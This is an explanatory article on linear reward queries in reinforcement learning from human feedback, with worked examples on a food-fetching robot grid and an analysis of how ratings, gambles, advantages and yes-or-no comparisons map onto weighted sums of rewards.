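# Linear reward queries: asking people for weighted sums of rewards over states

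## What is a linear reward query?

A linear reward query is a question that a learning program asks a person in order to find out what they value. The program names one or more situations, gives each a number called a weight, and asks for the weighted sum of how good they are. "How good is it to get an apple?" is the simplest case, with one situation and a weight of 1. "How much better is an apple than an ear of corn?" has two situations, with weights of 1 and −1. These queries are used in reward learning, a part of reinforcement learning in which the program starts without a goal and must work one out from human feedback.

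### States, policies and returns

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns to act in an environment by trial and error. At every step the agent is in some *state*, such as standing on a given square of a grid. It takes an action and ends up in a new state, which sometimes depends partly on chance. A *reward function* r assigns each state s a number r(s), higher for better states. A *policy* is a rule for what the agent does in each state, and a *trajectory* is the sequence of states it passes through when following that rule.

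The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards along it. Later rewards usually count for less: each further step into the future multiplies the reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. Because chance plays a part, researchers compare policies by their expected return,

G = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀ is the reward in the starting state, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on, and E stands for the average over everything that chance might do. The best policy is the one with the highest G.

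*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a robot that fetches food for a person. The robot can take four steps on a small grid, where walls block some of the ways, and more food is always better than less. The grid contains a cherry, an apple, an ear of corn and a pear. The layout leaves two plans that could be best. Policy A collects the cherry and the apple, and policy B collects the cherry and the corn. Which is better depends on the person's tastes, which the robot does not know.

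The original figure puts no numbers on the tastes. Suppose, then, that the true rewards are 0.9 for the cherry, 0.6 for the apple, 0.3 for the corn and 0.1 for the pear, with 0 for an empty square and no discounting. Policy A has a return of 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 and policy B a return of 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2, so the robot ought to follow A. (Strictly, a state in this world should also include which foods are still on the ground, or the robot could stand still and collect the same cherry for ever. The example sidesteps this by treating the picking up of each food as one state, which happens at most once.)

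We can also write these returns in terms of how often a policy visits each state, which is more useful for what follows. With the states in the order cherry, apple, corn, pear, policy A gives (1, 1, 0, 0) and policy B gives (1, 0, 1, 0). These are the policy's *visitation frequencies*, usually written f. Chance or discounting can make the entries fractional. For example, if the robot slipped and missed the apple one time in five, the apple's entry would drop to 0.8. The expected return is the sum of each state's frequency times its reward, G = f · r, where r lists the rewards. The agent can estimate f without consulting anybody, by trying a policy out and recording which states it visits, but it can't learn r this way.

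### Why ask a person at all

The best-known successes of reinforcement learning come from tasks in which the reward is easy to measure, such as whether a program wins at Go or how many steps a sorting algorithm takes. Most of what people want from machines is harder to measure. Lindner (2023), in *Algorithmic Foundations for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, his doctoral dissertation at ETH Zurich, gives the example of driving. A reward function for a self-driving car has to cover safety, comfort and efficiency, as a human driver does, and also give the agent a signal often enough to learn from. He cites Knox and colleagues, who reviewed the reward functions in research on autonomous driving and found that many fail basic consistency checks, even though specialists wrote them. Some miss important attributes of good driving, some have loopholes that an agent can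 exploit, and some contain extra terms, meant to speed up learning, that can lead to unsafe behaviour.

The alternative is to estimate the reward function from human feedback, which can be demonstrations of the task, ratings of the agent's behaviour, or judgements about which of two behaviours is better. The learner uses this feedback to build a *reward model*, its current estimate of r, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then searches for a policy with a high return under that model. One could also train the policy directly on the feedback, without a reward model. Lindner and colleagues argue against this because policies trained that way tend to carry over poorly to new environments, and because it is harder to combine different kinds of feedback.

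In the setting for which Lindner and colleagues wrote their definition, the agent can explore its environment freely but never receives a reward signal. It learns about r only by asking an expert questions, and every question takes up the expert's time. So it matters a good deal what form a question takes and how much the agent can learn from the answer.

### The definition

A linear reward query q consists of a set of states s₁, …, sₙ and a set of weights c₁, …, cₙ, one weight for each state. The answer is

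y = c₁r(s₁) + c₂r(s₂) + … + cₙr(sₙ) + ε.

Each r(sⱼ) is the true reward of a state, which the learner does not know, and each cⱼ is a known number that can be positive or negative. The sum is what a perfectly accurate person would reply. The last term, ε, is the error in the actual reply, drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and fixed variance σ². An earlier draft of the paper defined y as the sum without ε. The final definition includes ε, and Lindner keeps it in the dissertation.

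A mean of zero implies that the person is right on average and answers too high as often as too low. Lindner and colleagues simulated noise with a variance of 0.01, or a standard deviation of 0.1, in their small test worlds, where a program stood in for the human expert. With that much noise, a person asked about the apple, whose reward is 0.6, would answer between roughly 0.4 and 0.8 about 95% of the time.

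Whoever sets up the system decides which questions are possible, and this fixes the set of candidate queries and their weights. The learner picks a query from the set, and the person only supplies y. In principle the weights can be any numbers, but in practice they follow from the kind of question. In the experiments with single states, the candidates for a rating were all the states in the environment, each with a weight of 1. In another experiment, with a simulated swimming robot, the candidates were clips of five time steps, and again every weight was 1.

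The learner needs the correct weights to interpret an answer. A reply of 1.5 could be the reward for the cherry plus the apple, or for the cherry plus twice the corn, depending on the question. If a person counts the end of a clip double without saying so, their reply may still be a weighted sum of rewards, but its weights differ from those in the query the learner has on record, so the learner will draw the wrong conclusion.

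The definition adds noise once per answer, with the same variance whatever the weights are, and doesn't limit the size of the weights. Multiplying every weight by ten therefore makes the sum ten times larger without increasing the noise. A learner that can choose any weights could get an almost exact value for the apple by asking for a thousand times the apple's reward. A real person's error would presumably grow with the size of the weights, so the assumption of a fixed variance is reasonable for questions of similar size but not for a much wider range.

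### Three queries for the robot

When the number of states is finite, a query can be written as a vector c with one weight per state, and zero for every state the query leaves out. The answer is then y = c · r + ε. With the foods in the order cherry, apple, corn, pear, the true reward vector is r = (0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Here are three queries the robot could ask.

| Question to the person | Weight vector c | Answer without noise |
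|---|---|---|
| How good is the apple? | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0.6 |
| How good are the cherry and the apple together? | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 |
| How much better is the apple than the corn? | (0, 1, −1, 0) | 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 |

The vector (1, 1, 0, 0) is also the list of visitation frequencies of policy A, so when the robot asks for the total reward of the cherry and the apple, it is asking for the return of that policy. The apple's reward is 0.3 higher than the corn's. This equals the difference between the two policies' returns, 1.5 and 1.2, because both policies collect the cherry and its reward cancels out. A robot that knew only this difference could choose the better policy without knowing the cherry's reward.

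Each answer is a quantity on the scale of the reward function, rather than a yes or a no. For example, the answer to the question about apple and corn is how much the person prefers the apple to the corn.

### Linear in the rewards, not in the features

The word "linear" can be confusing because it also has an older meaning in reward learning. Many methods describe each state by a few measurable *features*, such as a car's speed and its distance from the next car, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of those features: r(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + …, where the φs are the features and the θs are unknown weights to learn. This is a strong assumption about what people value. Lindner and colleagues compare their method with five earlier ones, three of which can handle only rewards of this form.

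A linear reward query doesn't need that assumption. Its answer must be a weighted sum of rewards, but the rewards can depend on the features of a state in any way. Suppose that a person judges food by sweetness, and that the corn has a sweetness of 2, the apple 4, the cherry 6 and the pear 9. Multiplying sweetness by 0.15 gives the right reward for the corn (0.3), the apple (0.6) and the cherry (0.9). For the pear it gives 1.35, but the true reward is 0.1 because this person finds the pear sickly. No single multiplier fits all four foods. The query (0, 0, 1, 1) asks about the corn and the pear together, and its answer, 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, is still a weighted sum of rewards. A learner that assumed reward was proportional to sweetness would expect 1.65 because of an error in its reward model, not a problem with the query.

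Both kinds of linearity can hold at once. If the reward is linear in the features, the learner can use the query's weights to sum its states' features into one feature vector for the query. Lindner writes this as φ(q) = c₁φ(s₁) + … + cₙφ(sₙ). The answer is then also linear in the unknown θs, so the learner can estimate the reward by ordinary linear regression, with one data point per answer. This special case may be why people confuse the two kinds of linearity.

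Rewards can also depend on the action taken or on the transition from one state to the next. The query is then a weighted sum over state–action pairs or transitions instead of states. Lindner and colleagues allow for such rewards but use state rewards to simplify the exposition.

### Where the term comes from

Lindner and colleagues published the definition at NeurIPS in 2021 as part of a method for choosing which question to ask next. Earlier methods of that kind each worked with a particular sort of feedback. One asked people to compare two trajectories, and another asked them to rate a trajectory with a number. None of the five earlier methods in the paper's comparison, as first presented, accepted both ratings and comparisons. Lindner and colleagues wanted their method to accept either, about single states as well as whole trajectories, so they needed a common description of the questions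 that was general enough to cover the usual kinds and simple enough to calculate with.

Linear reward queries are restricted to weighted sums so that the learner can update its beliefs with an exact formula. Lindner and colleagues model the reward as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. Any weighted sum of these values is also Gaussian. Lindner and colleagues use this to prove that if the learner's beliefs about the reward form a Gaussian process before the answer to a linear reward query arrives, they still form one afterwards, so the learner can apply the exact formula to each new answer. Other kinds of answers generally require approximations, which Lindner and colleagues mention as a possible extension.

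Learning from linear reward queries resembles linear regression, which statisticians have long used to estimate unknown quantities from noisy weighted sums of them. It is closer still to the transductive linear bandit problem, which Fiez and colleagues posed in 2019. In that problem, a learner sees only noisy weighted sums of some hidden numbers and has to find the best option in a separate list, where each option's value is another weighted sum of the same numbers. Lindner and colleagues show that learning from linear reward queries is a special case of this problem when there are finitely many states and actions and a fixed list of policies to choose from.

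The definition does not cover everything in the project it was written for. For larger tasks, the researchers replaced the Gaussian process with a neural network. Lindner describes how they trained this reward model on comparisons between short clips, using a standard model of choice in which the probability of preferring a clip is not a linear function of the rewards.

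## Which kinds of feedback are exactly weighted sums of rewards?

Lindner and colleagues list three kinds of feedback that fit their definition: ratings of single states, returns of clips, and comparisons. Several others also fit. For feedback to fit, the learner must be able to write down every weight before it knows any of the rewards. A weight may depend on how the environment works, what the agent did or how the researcher worded the question, but not on the rewards, r. The person must also reply with the weighted sum itself, and there are many ways to get that wrong.

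The examples below use the earlier food rewards, r = (0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for the cherry, apple, corn and pear.

### Ratings, totals and differences

A rating of one state, such as the answer to the earlier question about the apple, is a weighted sum with a single weight of 1. The person doesn't need to know anything about the environment, but they must judge the state by itself. The empty square beside the apple has a reward of 0, so somebody who rates it highly because the apple is now within reach is reporting what can follow from that square rather than its own reward.

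They also need a steady scale. A person who rates out of ten will give the apple a 6 and the cherry a 9. The learner then learns ten times the true rewards, which is harmless because the same policy is still best. But Lindner points out that raters' scales are often arbitrary and can shift over time, which makes ratings hard to compare. If the apple gets a 6 in the morning and a 4 after lunch, no single reward function fits both ratings, and the learner can only treat the difference as noise.

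When a person gives the total reward of a clip, each state's weight is the number of times it appears. The earlier question about the cherry and the apple together, with its answer of 1.5, asked for such a total. The person has to add up the rewards, and the clip's value has to be the sum of its parts. If an apple is less welcome to someone who has just eaten a cherry, then "apple" and "apple after a cherry" are different states with different rewards. The total is still a weighted sum if the learner treats them as separate states, but the learner then has more unknown rewards to find.

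An average divides the same weights by the length N of the clip. Averaging over the two foods gives weights of (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0) and an answer of 0.75. The learner must know what the person averaged over. The robot's trip takes four steps, and counting the two empty squares as well halves the average to 1.5/4 = 0.375 without changing the total. A learner that multiplies an average by N to recover the total also multiplies the person's error by N, so an error of 0.1 in the average of a five-step clip becomes 0.5 in the total.

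A discounted total gives a weight of γᵗ to the state that the agent reaches t steps into the clip. With γ = 0.9, and the apple one step after the cherry, the weights are (1, 0.9, 0, 0) and the answer is 0.9 + 0.54 = 1.44. Using these weights assumes that the person discounts at the same rate as the learner, and from the same moment. A person who adds up the rewards without discounting will reply 1.5, and the learner will attribute the extra 0.06 to higher rewards for the food. The mismatch gets worse in longer clips, because the weight drops to 0.35 after ten steps. The learner can easily avoid this problem by asking for plain totals and doing the discounting itself when it searches for a policy.

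The weights for a difference between two clips are the weights of one clip minus those of the other. "How much better are the cherry and the pear than the apple and the corn?" has weights (1, −1, −1, 1) and the answer 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1. For two single states, the weights are 1 and −1, as in the earlier question about apple and corn. If the person's ratings are all 0.2 too high, the excess cancels out when the two clips are the same length, so a difference isn't affected by some of the drift that distorts ratings. But the person must say how much better one clip is, not only which one they prefer.

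### Indifference between a sure thing and a gamble

Weights can also be probabilities. Offer the person a choice between an apple for certain and a gamble that pays a cherry with probability p and a pear otherwise. If p is 1 they will take the gamble, since they like cherries best, and if p is 0 they will take the apple. Somewhere in between they won't mind which they get. Utility theory assumes that a person values a gamble at the average of its prizes, each weighted by its probability. At the point of indifference, then,

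r(apple) = p · r(cherry) + (1 − p) · r(pear).

Moving everything to one side gives

r(apple) − p · r(cherry) − (1 − p) · r(pear) = 0,

which is a linear reward query with the answer zero. In the example, 0.6 = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), so p = 0.625. The weight vector is (−0.625, 1, 0, −0.375).

This procedure is the *standard gamble*, which goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern's work in the 1940s. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) describes how it works in medicine. The interviewer asks the patient to imagine having a health condition that limits their activities, and asks whether they would take a new drug that cures it with probability p and otherwise causes a painless death. The interviewer repeats the question with other values of p until the patient's preference changes.

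Unlike in an ordinary query, the person supplies the weights, through p, and the answer is always zero. An error in p is therefore an error in the weights, which the definition treats as known. If the person says 0.7 instead of 0.625, the true weighted sum is −0.06, but the learner records it as 0. The size of this mistake is the error in p times the difference in reward between the two prizes (0.075 × 0.8), and the learner doesn't know that difference. Another weakness is that a reward function of zero everywhere satisfies every answer of zero.

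The usual remedy for both problems is to fix the ends of the scale. Chajewska and colleagues describe giving the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0, and using them as the prizes in every gamble. The equation then reduces to r(apple) = p, and the apple is worth 0.625 on this scale. The patient's p is now a rating of one state with a weight of 1, and its error no longer depends on anything unknown.

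Other queries can also be read as lotteries. If the weights are positive and add up to 1, the weighted sum is the expected reward of a random draw. The average of the cherry and the apple, for example, is the value of a coin toss between them. If the weights add up to zero, as in (1, −1, −1, 1), the query compares two lotteries. Half of the answer to this query is the value of a coin toss between the cherry and the pear (0.5) minus the value of a coin toss between the apple and the corn (0.45). People who find it strange to add up rewards might still be able to answer the same question as a choice between lotteries.

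This depends on people valuing gambles at their average, which they often don't do. In 2001 Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker proposed corrections to the standard methods of measuring utility because common departures from the theory bias the results. Suppose a cautious person treats a 75% chance as if it were 62.5%. They will report indifference at p = 0.75, and a learner given the true rewards of the cherry and the pear will calculate the apple's reward as 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, when it is 0.6. Repeating the question won't correct this error, because the person will make it each time.

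The search for p also causes problems. According to Chajewska and colleagues, people need training before they can answer such questions, and a significant percentage still give inconsistent answers. Answers are least reliable near the point of indifference, which is what the interviewer is trying to find, and the final value depends on the order in which the interviewer tries the probabilities. The search also takes many questions for each outcome, and their example, a decision about prenatal testing, has more than 70 outcomes. They therefore gave up the search. Their program asks about an outcome at a single value of p and may then move on to a different outcome. A yes or no at p = 0.5 shows only whether the utility is above or below 0.5. That is an inequality, so their questions are not linear reward queries, even though they are based on the standard gamble, which is one.

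### The return of a known policy

A person may also judge a whole policy, in which case the answer is its expected return and the weights are its visitation frequencies f. For the robot that follows policy A but misses the apple one time in five, the answer is 0.9 + 0.48 = 1.38. If trips go on forever with discounting, the return can also be read as a lottery. Suppose the trip stops after each step with probability 1 − γ. The chance that it stops in a particular state is 1 − γ times that state's visitation frequency, so the return is the expected reward at the stopping point divided by 1 − γ.

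The learner can work out f, but the person in effect has to know it too, because they are averaging over runs they may never have seen. If they watch a single run in which the robot happens to miss the apple, they will probably answer 0.9. That total is correct for the clip, so the learner should record it with the clip's weights, (1, 0, 0, 0). If it records the policy's weights instead, it will underestimate the food's reward.

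### The advantage of an action

People who train an animal or a robot often respond to a single action. Their "good" or "bad" can be read as comparing that action with what the learner usually does. The *advantage* of an action is the expected return from taking it now and following the policy afterwards, minus the expected return from following the policy from the start. For a fixed, known policy, the advantage is a weighted sum of state rewards.

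Start with the *value* V(s), the expected return of the policy from state s onwards. It equals the reward in s plus γ times the average value of the next state. Let P be the matrix whose row for s lists the probabilities of each next state under the policy. For all states together,

V = r + γPV.

Subtracting γPV from both sides gives (I − γP)V = r, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. When γ is below 1 the matrix I − γP has an inverse, so

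V = (I − γP)⁻¹ r.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) sets out the same steps. The inverse equals I + γP + γ²P² + …, and its row for s gives the expected discounted number of visits to every state for an agent that starts in s. Researchers call this matrix the *successor representation*. It contains no information about rewards, so it gives the expected return of a learned policy for any reward function, as *Successor Feature Representations* (2021) notes. Conventions differ on whether to count the current state. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, starts with the next state because its rewards arrive on entering a state. The learner's weights have to follow the same convention as its rewards.

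Now let the agent take action a in state s. Write pₐ for the row of next-state probabilities after a, and p for the row under the policy. The return with a is r(s) + γpₐV, and the return without it is r(s) + γpV. The reward of the present state cancels, and the advantage is

A(s, a) = γ(pₐ − p)V = γ(pₐ − p)(I − γP)⁻¹ r.

Everything in front of r is the weight vector, and the learner can compute it from the policy and the environment alone. (If rewards depend on actions as well, the immediate rewards don't cancel, but the advantage is still a weighted sum, over state–action pairs.)

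Suppose the robot is at the cherry and can step to the apple or the corn, after which the trip ends. It follows policy A, which takes it to the apple. With γ = 0.9, the value at the cherry is 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.44. If it turns to the corn instead, the return is 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 1.17. The advantage of turning to the corn is therefore −0.27, and the weight vector is (0, −0.9, 0.9, 0).

Ng and Russell used the same matrix in 2000 to describe all the reward functions under which a given policy is best. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives their condition for a policy that takes the same action a₁ in every state: (P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ r must have no negative entry for any other action a, which means that no action has a positive advantage. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove the condition with the same cancellation of the present state's reward.

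Whether people give advantages as feedback is an empirical question. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, argue that the advantage is a good model of human feedback because it matches three things a skilled trainer may do. Trainers may praise a good action less as it becomes a habit, just as its advantage shrinks to zero. They may give stronger feedback for bigger improvements. They may also praise a mediocre action while the learner is doing something worse, then scold it for the same action once it has learned something better. For example, if the robot usually went on from the cherry to the pear, turning to the corn would have an advantage of 0.9 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.18. Once the robot has learned to fetch the apple, the same turn has an advantage of −0.27.

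They tested this by asking online workers to train a virtual dog, which had to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. Participants gave each step feedback from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise). In the first two rounds, depending on the group, the dog walked through the green squares ("bad"), took a safe detour ("alright") or took the shortest safe route ("good"). In the third round every dog took the detour, so its first step was the same action in the same place for all groups, and only its past behaviour differed. Average feedback on that step was 9.8 for the formerly bad dog, −18.3 for the alright dog and −10.8 for the good one.

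This is good evidence that feedback depends on the learner's current policy, but weaker evidence for the advantage formula. Advantages average out to zero over the actions the policy would take, a fact used in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), a later analysis of the training algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea. A dog that always takes the detour should therefore get a 0 for taking it again, because pₐ equals p, every weight in the query is zero, and any reply is just noise. Yet participants gave the alright dog clearly negative feedback, no better than they gave the good dog, which had got worse. They may have been comparing the dog partly with the route they wanted to teach it. If people judge an action against the best possible policy, the weights depend on the unknown rewards, and their feedback no longer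 answers a linear reward query.

Giving an advantage also requires the person to know more than the other kinds of feedback do. They need to know where each action leads and what the agent would otherwise have done, which MacGlashan and colleagues say a trainer has to estimate by watching. If the agent learns between replies, each reply has its own weight vector, and a person who still has the agent's earlier behavior in mind is reporting a different weighted sum. MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm is less affected by this because it uses the feedback to adjust the policy directly instead of estimating rewards. In a follow-up, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), trainers could reply only with −1, 0 or 1. That is enough to push a policy in the right direction, but a learner that uses the reply as a weighted sum needs the actual size of the advantage.

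### The cases in one table

The discounted total and the advantage use γ = 0.9, and the other rows have no discounting.

| Feedback | Weights | Food example | Answer without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of one state | 1 | Apple: (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0.6 |
| Total for a clip | Number of visits to each state | Cherry, then apple: (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1.5 |
| Average over a clip | Number of visits divided by N | The same two foods: (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0) | 0.75 |
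| Discounted total | γᵗ for the state at step t | Cherry, then apple: (1, 0.9, 0, 0) | 1.44 |
| Difference between two states | 1 and −1 | Apple minus corn: (0, 1, −1, 0) | 0.3 |
| Difference between two clips | One clip's weights minus the other's | Cherry and pear minus apple and corn: (1, −1, −1, 1) | 0.1 |
| Indifference between a sure state and a gamble | 1 for the sure state, −p and −(1 − p) for the prizes | Apple against cherry or pear: (−0.625, 1, 0, −0.375) | 0 |
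| Expected return of a known policy | Visitation frequencies f | Policy A, missing one apple in five: (1, 0.8, 0, 0) | 1.38 |
| Advantage of an action under a known policy | γ(pₐ − p)(I − γP)⁻¹ | Turning to the corn under policy A: (0, −0.9, 0.9, 0) | −0.27 |

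## Can a yes-or-no comparison be treated as a weighted sum?

Someone asked to compare an apple with an ear of corn will usually just say "the apple". The answer to the linear reward query (0, 1, −1, 0) is the size of the difference in reward, 0.3, which can't be determined from one yes-or-no answer. It can be estimated by averaging many such answers if people's choices vary in the right way.

### Right on average

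Write d for the reward of the first option minus the reward of the second. Lindner and colleagues assume that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the person prefers the first option with probability

P = (1 + d)/2.

Somebody who likes both options equally picks each half the time, and somebody facing the largest possible difference, d = 1, always picks the better one. For the apple and the corn, d is 0.3, so the person picks the apple 65% of the time. A rule that turns differences in reward into probabilities is called a *link function*. This one is the *linear link*, because the probability rises in a straight line with d.

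Now record the answer as y = +1 when the person prefers the first option and y = −1 when they prefer the second. The expected answer is

E[y] = (1 + d)/2 − (1 − d)/2 = d.

For the apple and the corn, this is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3. Each answer therefore equals the true difference plus an error that averages to zero, as the definition of a linear reward query requires.

The error is large, though. It is 0.7 when the person says "apple" and −1.3 when they say "corn". Since y² is always 1, the variance is

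Var[y] = E[y²] − (E[y])² = 1 − d²,

which is 0.91 here. The simulated numerical answers described earlier had a noise variance of 0.01, so it takes 91 comparisons to measure the difference as precisely as one such number would. The grid-world experiments of Lindner and colleagues allow for this gap: their learning curves stop after 10 ratings but run to 300 comparisons.

The definition also requires Gaussian noise with a fixed variance, but this noise takes only two values, and its variance depends on d. Lindner and colleagues replace it with Gaussian noise on the grounds that the original noise is *sub-Gaussian*, meaning that large errors are no more likely than under some Gaussian distribution. Any error with a mean of zero and a fixed limit on its size is sub-Gaussian.

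The replacement doesn't change the average, so a learner that keeps asking about the same pair will still arrive at the right difference. But a learner that assumes a variance of 1 for every question will give some answers too little weight. For the cherry and the pear, d is 0.8 and the variance is only 0.36, so the learner overestimates the variance almost threefold. A Gaussian model also doesn't restrict the rewards to between 0 and 1, so a run of identical answers can push the estimated difference above 1.

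### Where the linear link comes from

The formula is older than linear reward queries. Ailon, Karnin and Joachims used it in *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits* (2014) for a problem in which a system repeatedly shows a user two options, such as two rankings of search results, and the only feedback is which one the user picks. They wanted to solve this problem with existing algorithms for the ordinary bandit problem, in which the system tries one option at a time and receives a numerical payoff.

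With a linear link, an option of value v wins with probability (1 + v − m)/2 against rivals drawn at random from a fixed pool with average value m. If a win counts as a reward of 1, the expected reward rises linearly with v, so an ordinary bandit algorithm that looks for the highest reward will find the most valuable option. With a curved link, the chance of winning would also depend on how the rivals' values spread around m. The linear link also helps when chance affects what a robot does. If a person watches one trip under each of two policies and picks the better trip, the link makes their average answer equal to the difference between the two expected returns.

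Ailon and colleagues proved their main results for the linear link but also ran simulations with two others. They used six options with values between 0.2 and 0.8, and averaged 400 runs of up to 32,000 steps. Under their logistic link, an option worth 0.8 beats one worth 0.2 only 65% of the time, compared with 80% under the linear link. In every setting, the best algorithm was a heuristic that runs two ordinary bandit algorithms against each other. Each picks an option, and the one whose option wins receives a point as its payoff. So a method that treats choices as payoffs can work under several links. However, finding the best option only requires learning which option beats the others, whereas a reward learner needs the sizes of the rewards because it has to add them together.

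Ailon and colleagues also used a table of preferences among six options that earlier researchers had estimated from a working search engine. The most lopsided pair split 61% to 39%, and a straight line fits almost any smooth curve over so small a range. But option D beats E 54% of the time and E beats F 51% of the time, while D and F tie. If each option had a fixed value and a higher value always meant a better chance of winning, D would beat F at least as often as it beats E. Sampling error could explain this. If it doesn't, no increasing link function, straight or curved, fits the data.

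Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019) moved from single options to trajectories in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their weights are the differences between two clips in how often each state–action pair occurs. They code the answers as ½ and −½, absorb the slope of the line into the rewards, and estimate the rewards by Bayesian linear regression. Because the linear link gives the error a mean of zero, they could prove what they believe to be the first performance guarantee for reinforcement learning from preferences. With S states, A actions and T steps, the total return lost by not always following the best policy grows in the long run, with high probability, at a rate of S√(2AT log A), so the loss per step shrinks towards zero.

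### The straight line and the logistic curve

Most work on comparisons uses a logistic curve instead, usually under the name of the *Bradley–Terry model*. If we scale it to have the same slope as the linear link at d = 0, it is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−2d)).

The last column of this table gives the long-run average of the answers, coded as +1 and −1, when the person follows the logistic curve. The learner assumes the straight line, so it takes this average to be d.

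| True difference d | P, linear link | P, logistic curve | Difference the linear learner infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.622 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.731 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.881 | 0.76 |
| 1.5 | 1.25 (impossible) | 0.953 | 0.91 |

The choice of link hardly matters when the difference d between the two options is below about 0.5. Even at d = 0.5, a researcher would need roughly 2,000 answers to the same question to reliably tell the linear link's probability of 0.75 from the logistic link's 0.731. But at d = 1, people never pick the worse option under the linear link and pick it about 12% of the time under the logistic one. A learner that assumes the linear link, when the person answering follows the logistic one, will underestimate large differences more than small ones, because it treats the flattening of the curve as a flattening of the rewards.

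The logistic curve never gives probabilities above 1, as the straight line does when d is greater than 1. Lindner and colleagues used the logistic curve with their neural network, which meant their updates had to be approximate.

### Long clips

The linear formula can give an impossible probability even when the clips are short. The cherry and the apple together are worth 1.5, and the corn and the pear 0.4. The difference d is 1.1, so the formula gives a probability of 1.05. If each clip has N steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the difference can be as large as N. Comparing single states can cause the same problem if their rewards cover a wider range. In the grid worlds of Lindner and colleagues, the rewards run from −1 to 1, so two objects can differ by almost 2, and the formula is only sure to give a valid probability if we halve d first.

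One remedy is to cap the probability at 1, but then every difference above 1 produces the same answers. The other is to divide the difference, d, by the largest value it could have. For clips of N steps, this means comparing average rewards instead of totals, with P = (1 + d/N)/2. Novoseller and colleagues scaled their simulated linear answers this way and noted that the resulting preferences were noisier than under any of the logistic models they tested.

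The extra noise can be severe. For example, two clips of 40 steps, the length Lindner and colleagues used with their neural network, might be identical except that one contains an apple where the other contains corn. After rescaling, the difference is 0.3/40 = 0.0075, and the simulated person picks the clip with the apple 50.4% of the time. Distinguishing this from a coin toss at two standard errors takes about 71,000 answers, whereas comparing the apple with the corn directly takes about 40. The loss depends on how the clips differ, however. If one clip is better by 0.3 at every step, the average difference is still 0.3 and rescaling loses nothing.

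A further problem with real people is that rescaling changes what the learner assumes but not how people choose. A viewer who notices that the two clips differ only in the apple and the corn may well pick the apple 65% of the time, as before. The learner will then treat the average answer of 0.3 as a difference in average reward, multiply it by 40, and conclude that the apple is worth 12 more than the corn.

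### When the wrong link does little harm

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every policy's return by that number, so the best policy stays the best. The agent therefore needs to know only the *direction* of the reward vector, meaning the rewards up to a common positive factor. A wrong link is harmless if it shrinks all the estimates by the same proportion, but may not be if it shrinks some much more than others.

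Under certain conditions the shrinkage is exactly uniform. Brillinger studied regression with Gaussian inputs and a non-linear response in 1982, and Plan and Vershynin (2015), in *The generalized Lasso with non-linear observations*, extended such results to unknown vectors with additional structure, such as few non-zero entries. In the notation used here, the learner sees answers y = f(c · r), where f is a function it doesn't know. This function can be random, jump, and give the same answer for many inputs, so it can describe a yes-or-no choice. Plan and Vershynin show that ordinary least squares, which treats the answers as linear, still recovers a multiple of r.

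To see why, suppose that r has length 1 and that the weights in c are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero. Split c into a part that points along r and a remainder at right angles to it. For Gaussian vectors these two parts are independent. The answer depends only on the part along r, so it carries no information about the remainder, and when the learner averages y times c over many questions, the remainder cancels out. The average points along r, and its length is

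μ = E[f(g) · g],

where g is a standard Gaussian number. Least squares works from this average, so it finds μr.

The argument depends on several conditions:

- The weight vectors are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. The weights within a vector may be correlated, and the learner needn't know how.
- The answer depends on the question only through the weighted sum c · r, by the same rule f every time.
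- μ is not zero. It is positive for any link under which a larger sum makes a "yes" more likely.

With n rewards to learn and m answers, where m is well above n, the error is at most a constant times (σ√n + η)/√m, with at least 99% probability. Here σ and η measure how far the answers scatter around the best straight line. Quadrupling the number of answers halves this bound. *The LASSO with Non-linear Measurements is Equivalent to One With Linear Measurements* (2015) gives a more precise result for problems with very many unknowns, showing that the error approaches the error the same method would make on truly linear answers with slope μ and noise variance σ².

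The result also covers a person who never makes a mistake, saying "yes" exactly when the weighted sum is positive. In that case μ is about 0.8, and least squares still finds the right direction. Logistic regression, the standard method for the Bradley–Terry model, has more trouble with this case. Plan and Vershynin point out that its usual theory breaks down when people's choices contain too little noise.

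Real comparisons don't meet the first condition. Their weights are mostly zeros, with a few whole numbers such as 1 and −1, and a learner that chooses each question based on earlier answers isn't drawing its questions independently. How much this matters depends on how decisive the person is. Suppose the learner asks about all six pairs of foods equally often, and the person's answers follow the logistic curve. Relative to their average, the true rewards are 0.425 for the cherry, 0.125 for the apple, −0.175 for the corn and −0.375 for the pear. In the long run, least squares estimates them as 0.37, 0.12, −0.16 and −0.33. Every value shrinks by a similar proportion, between 8% and 12%.

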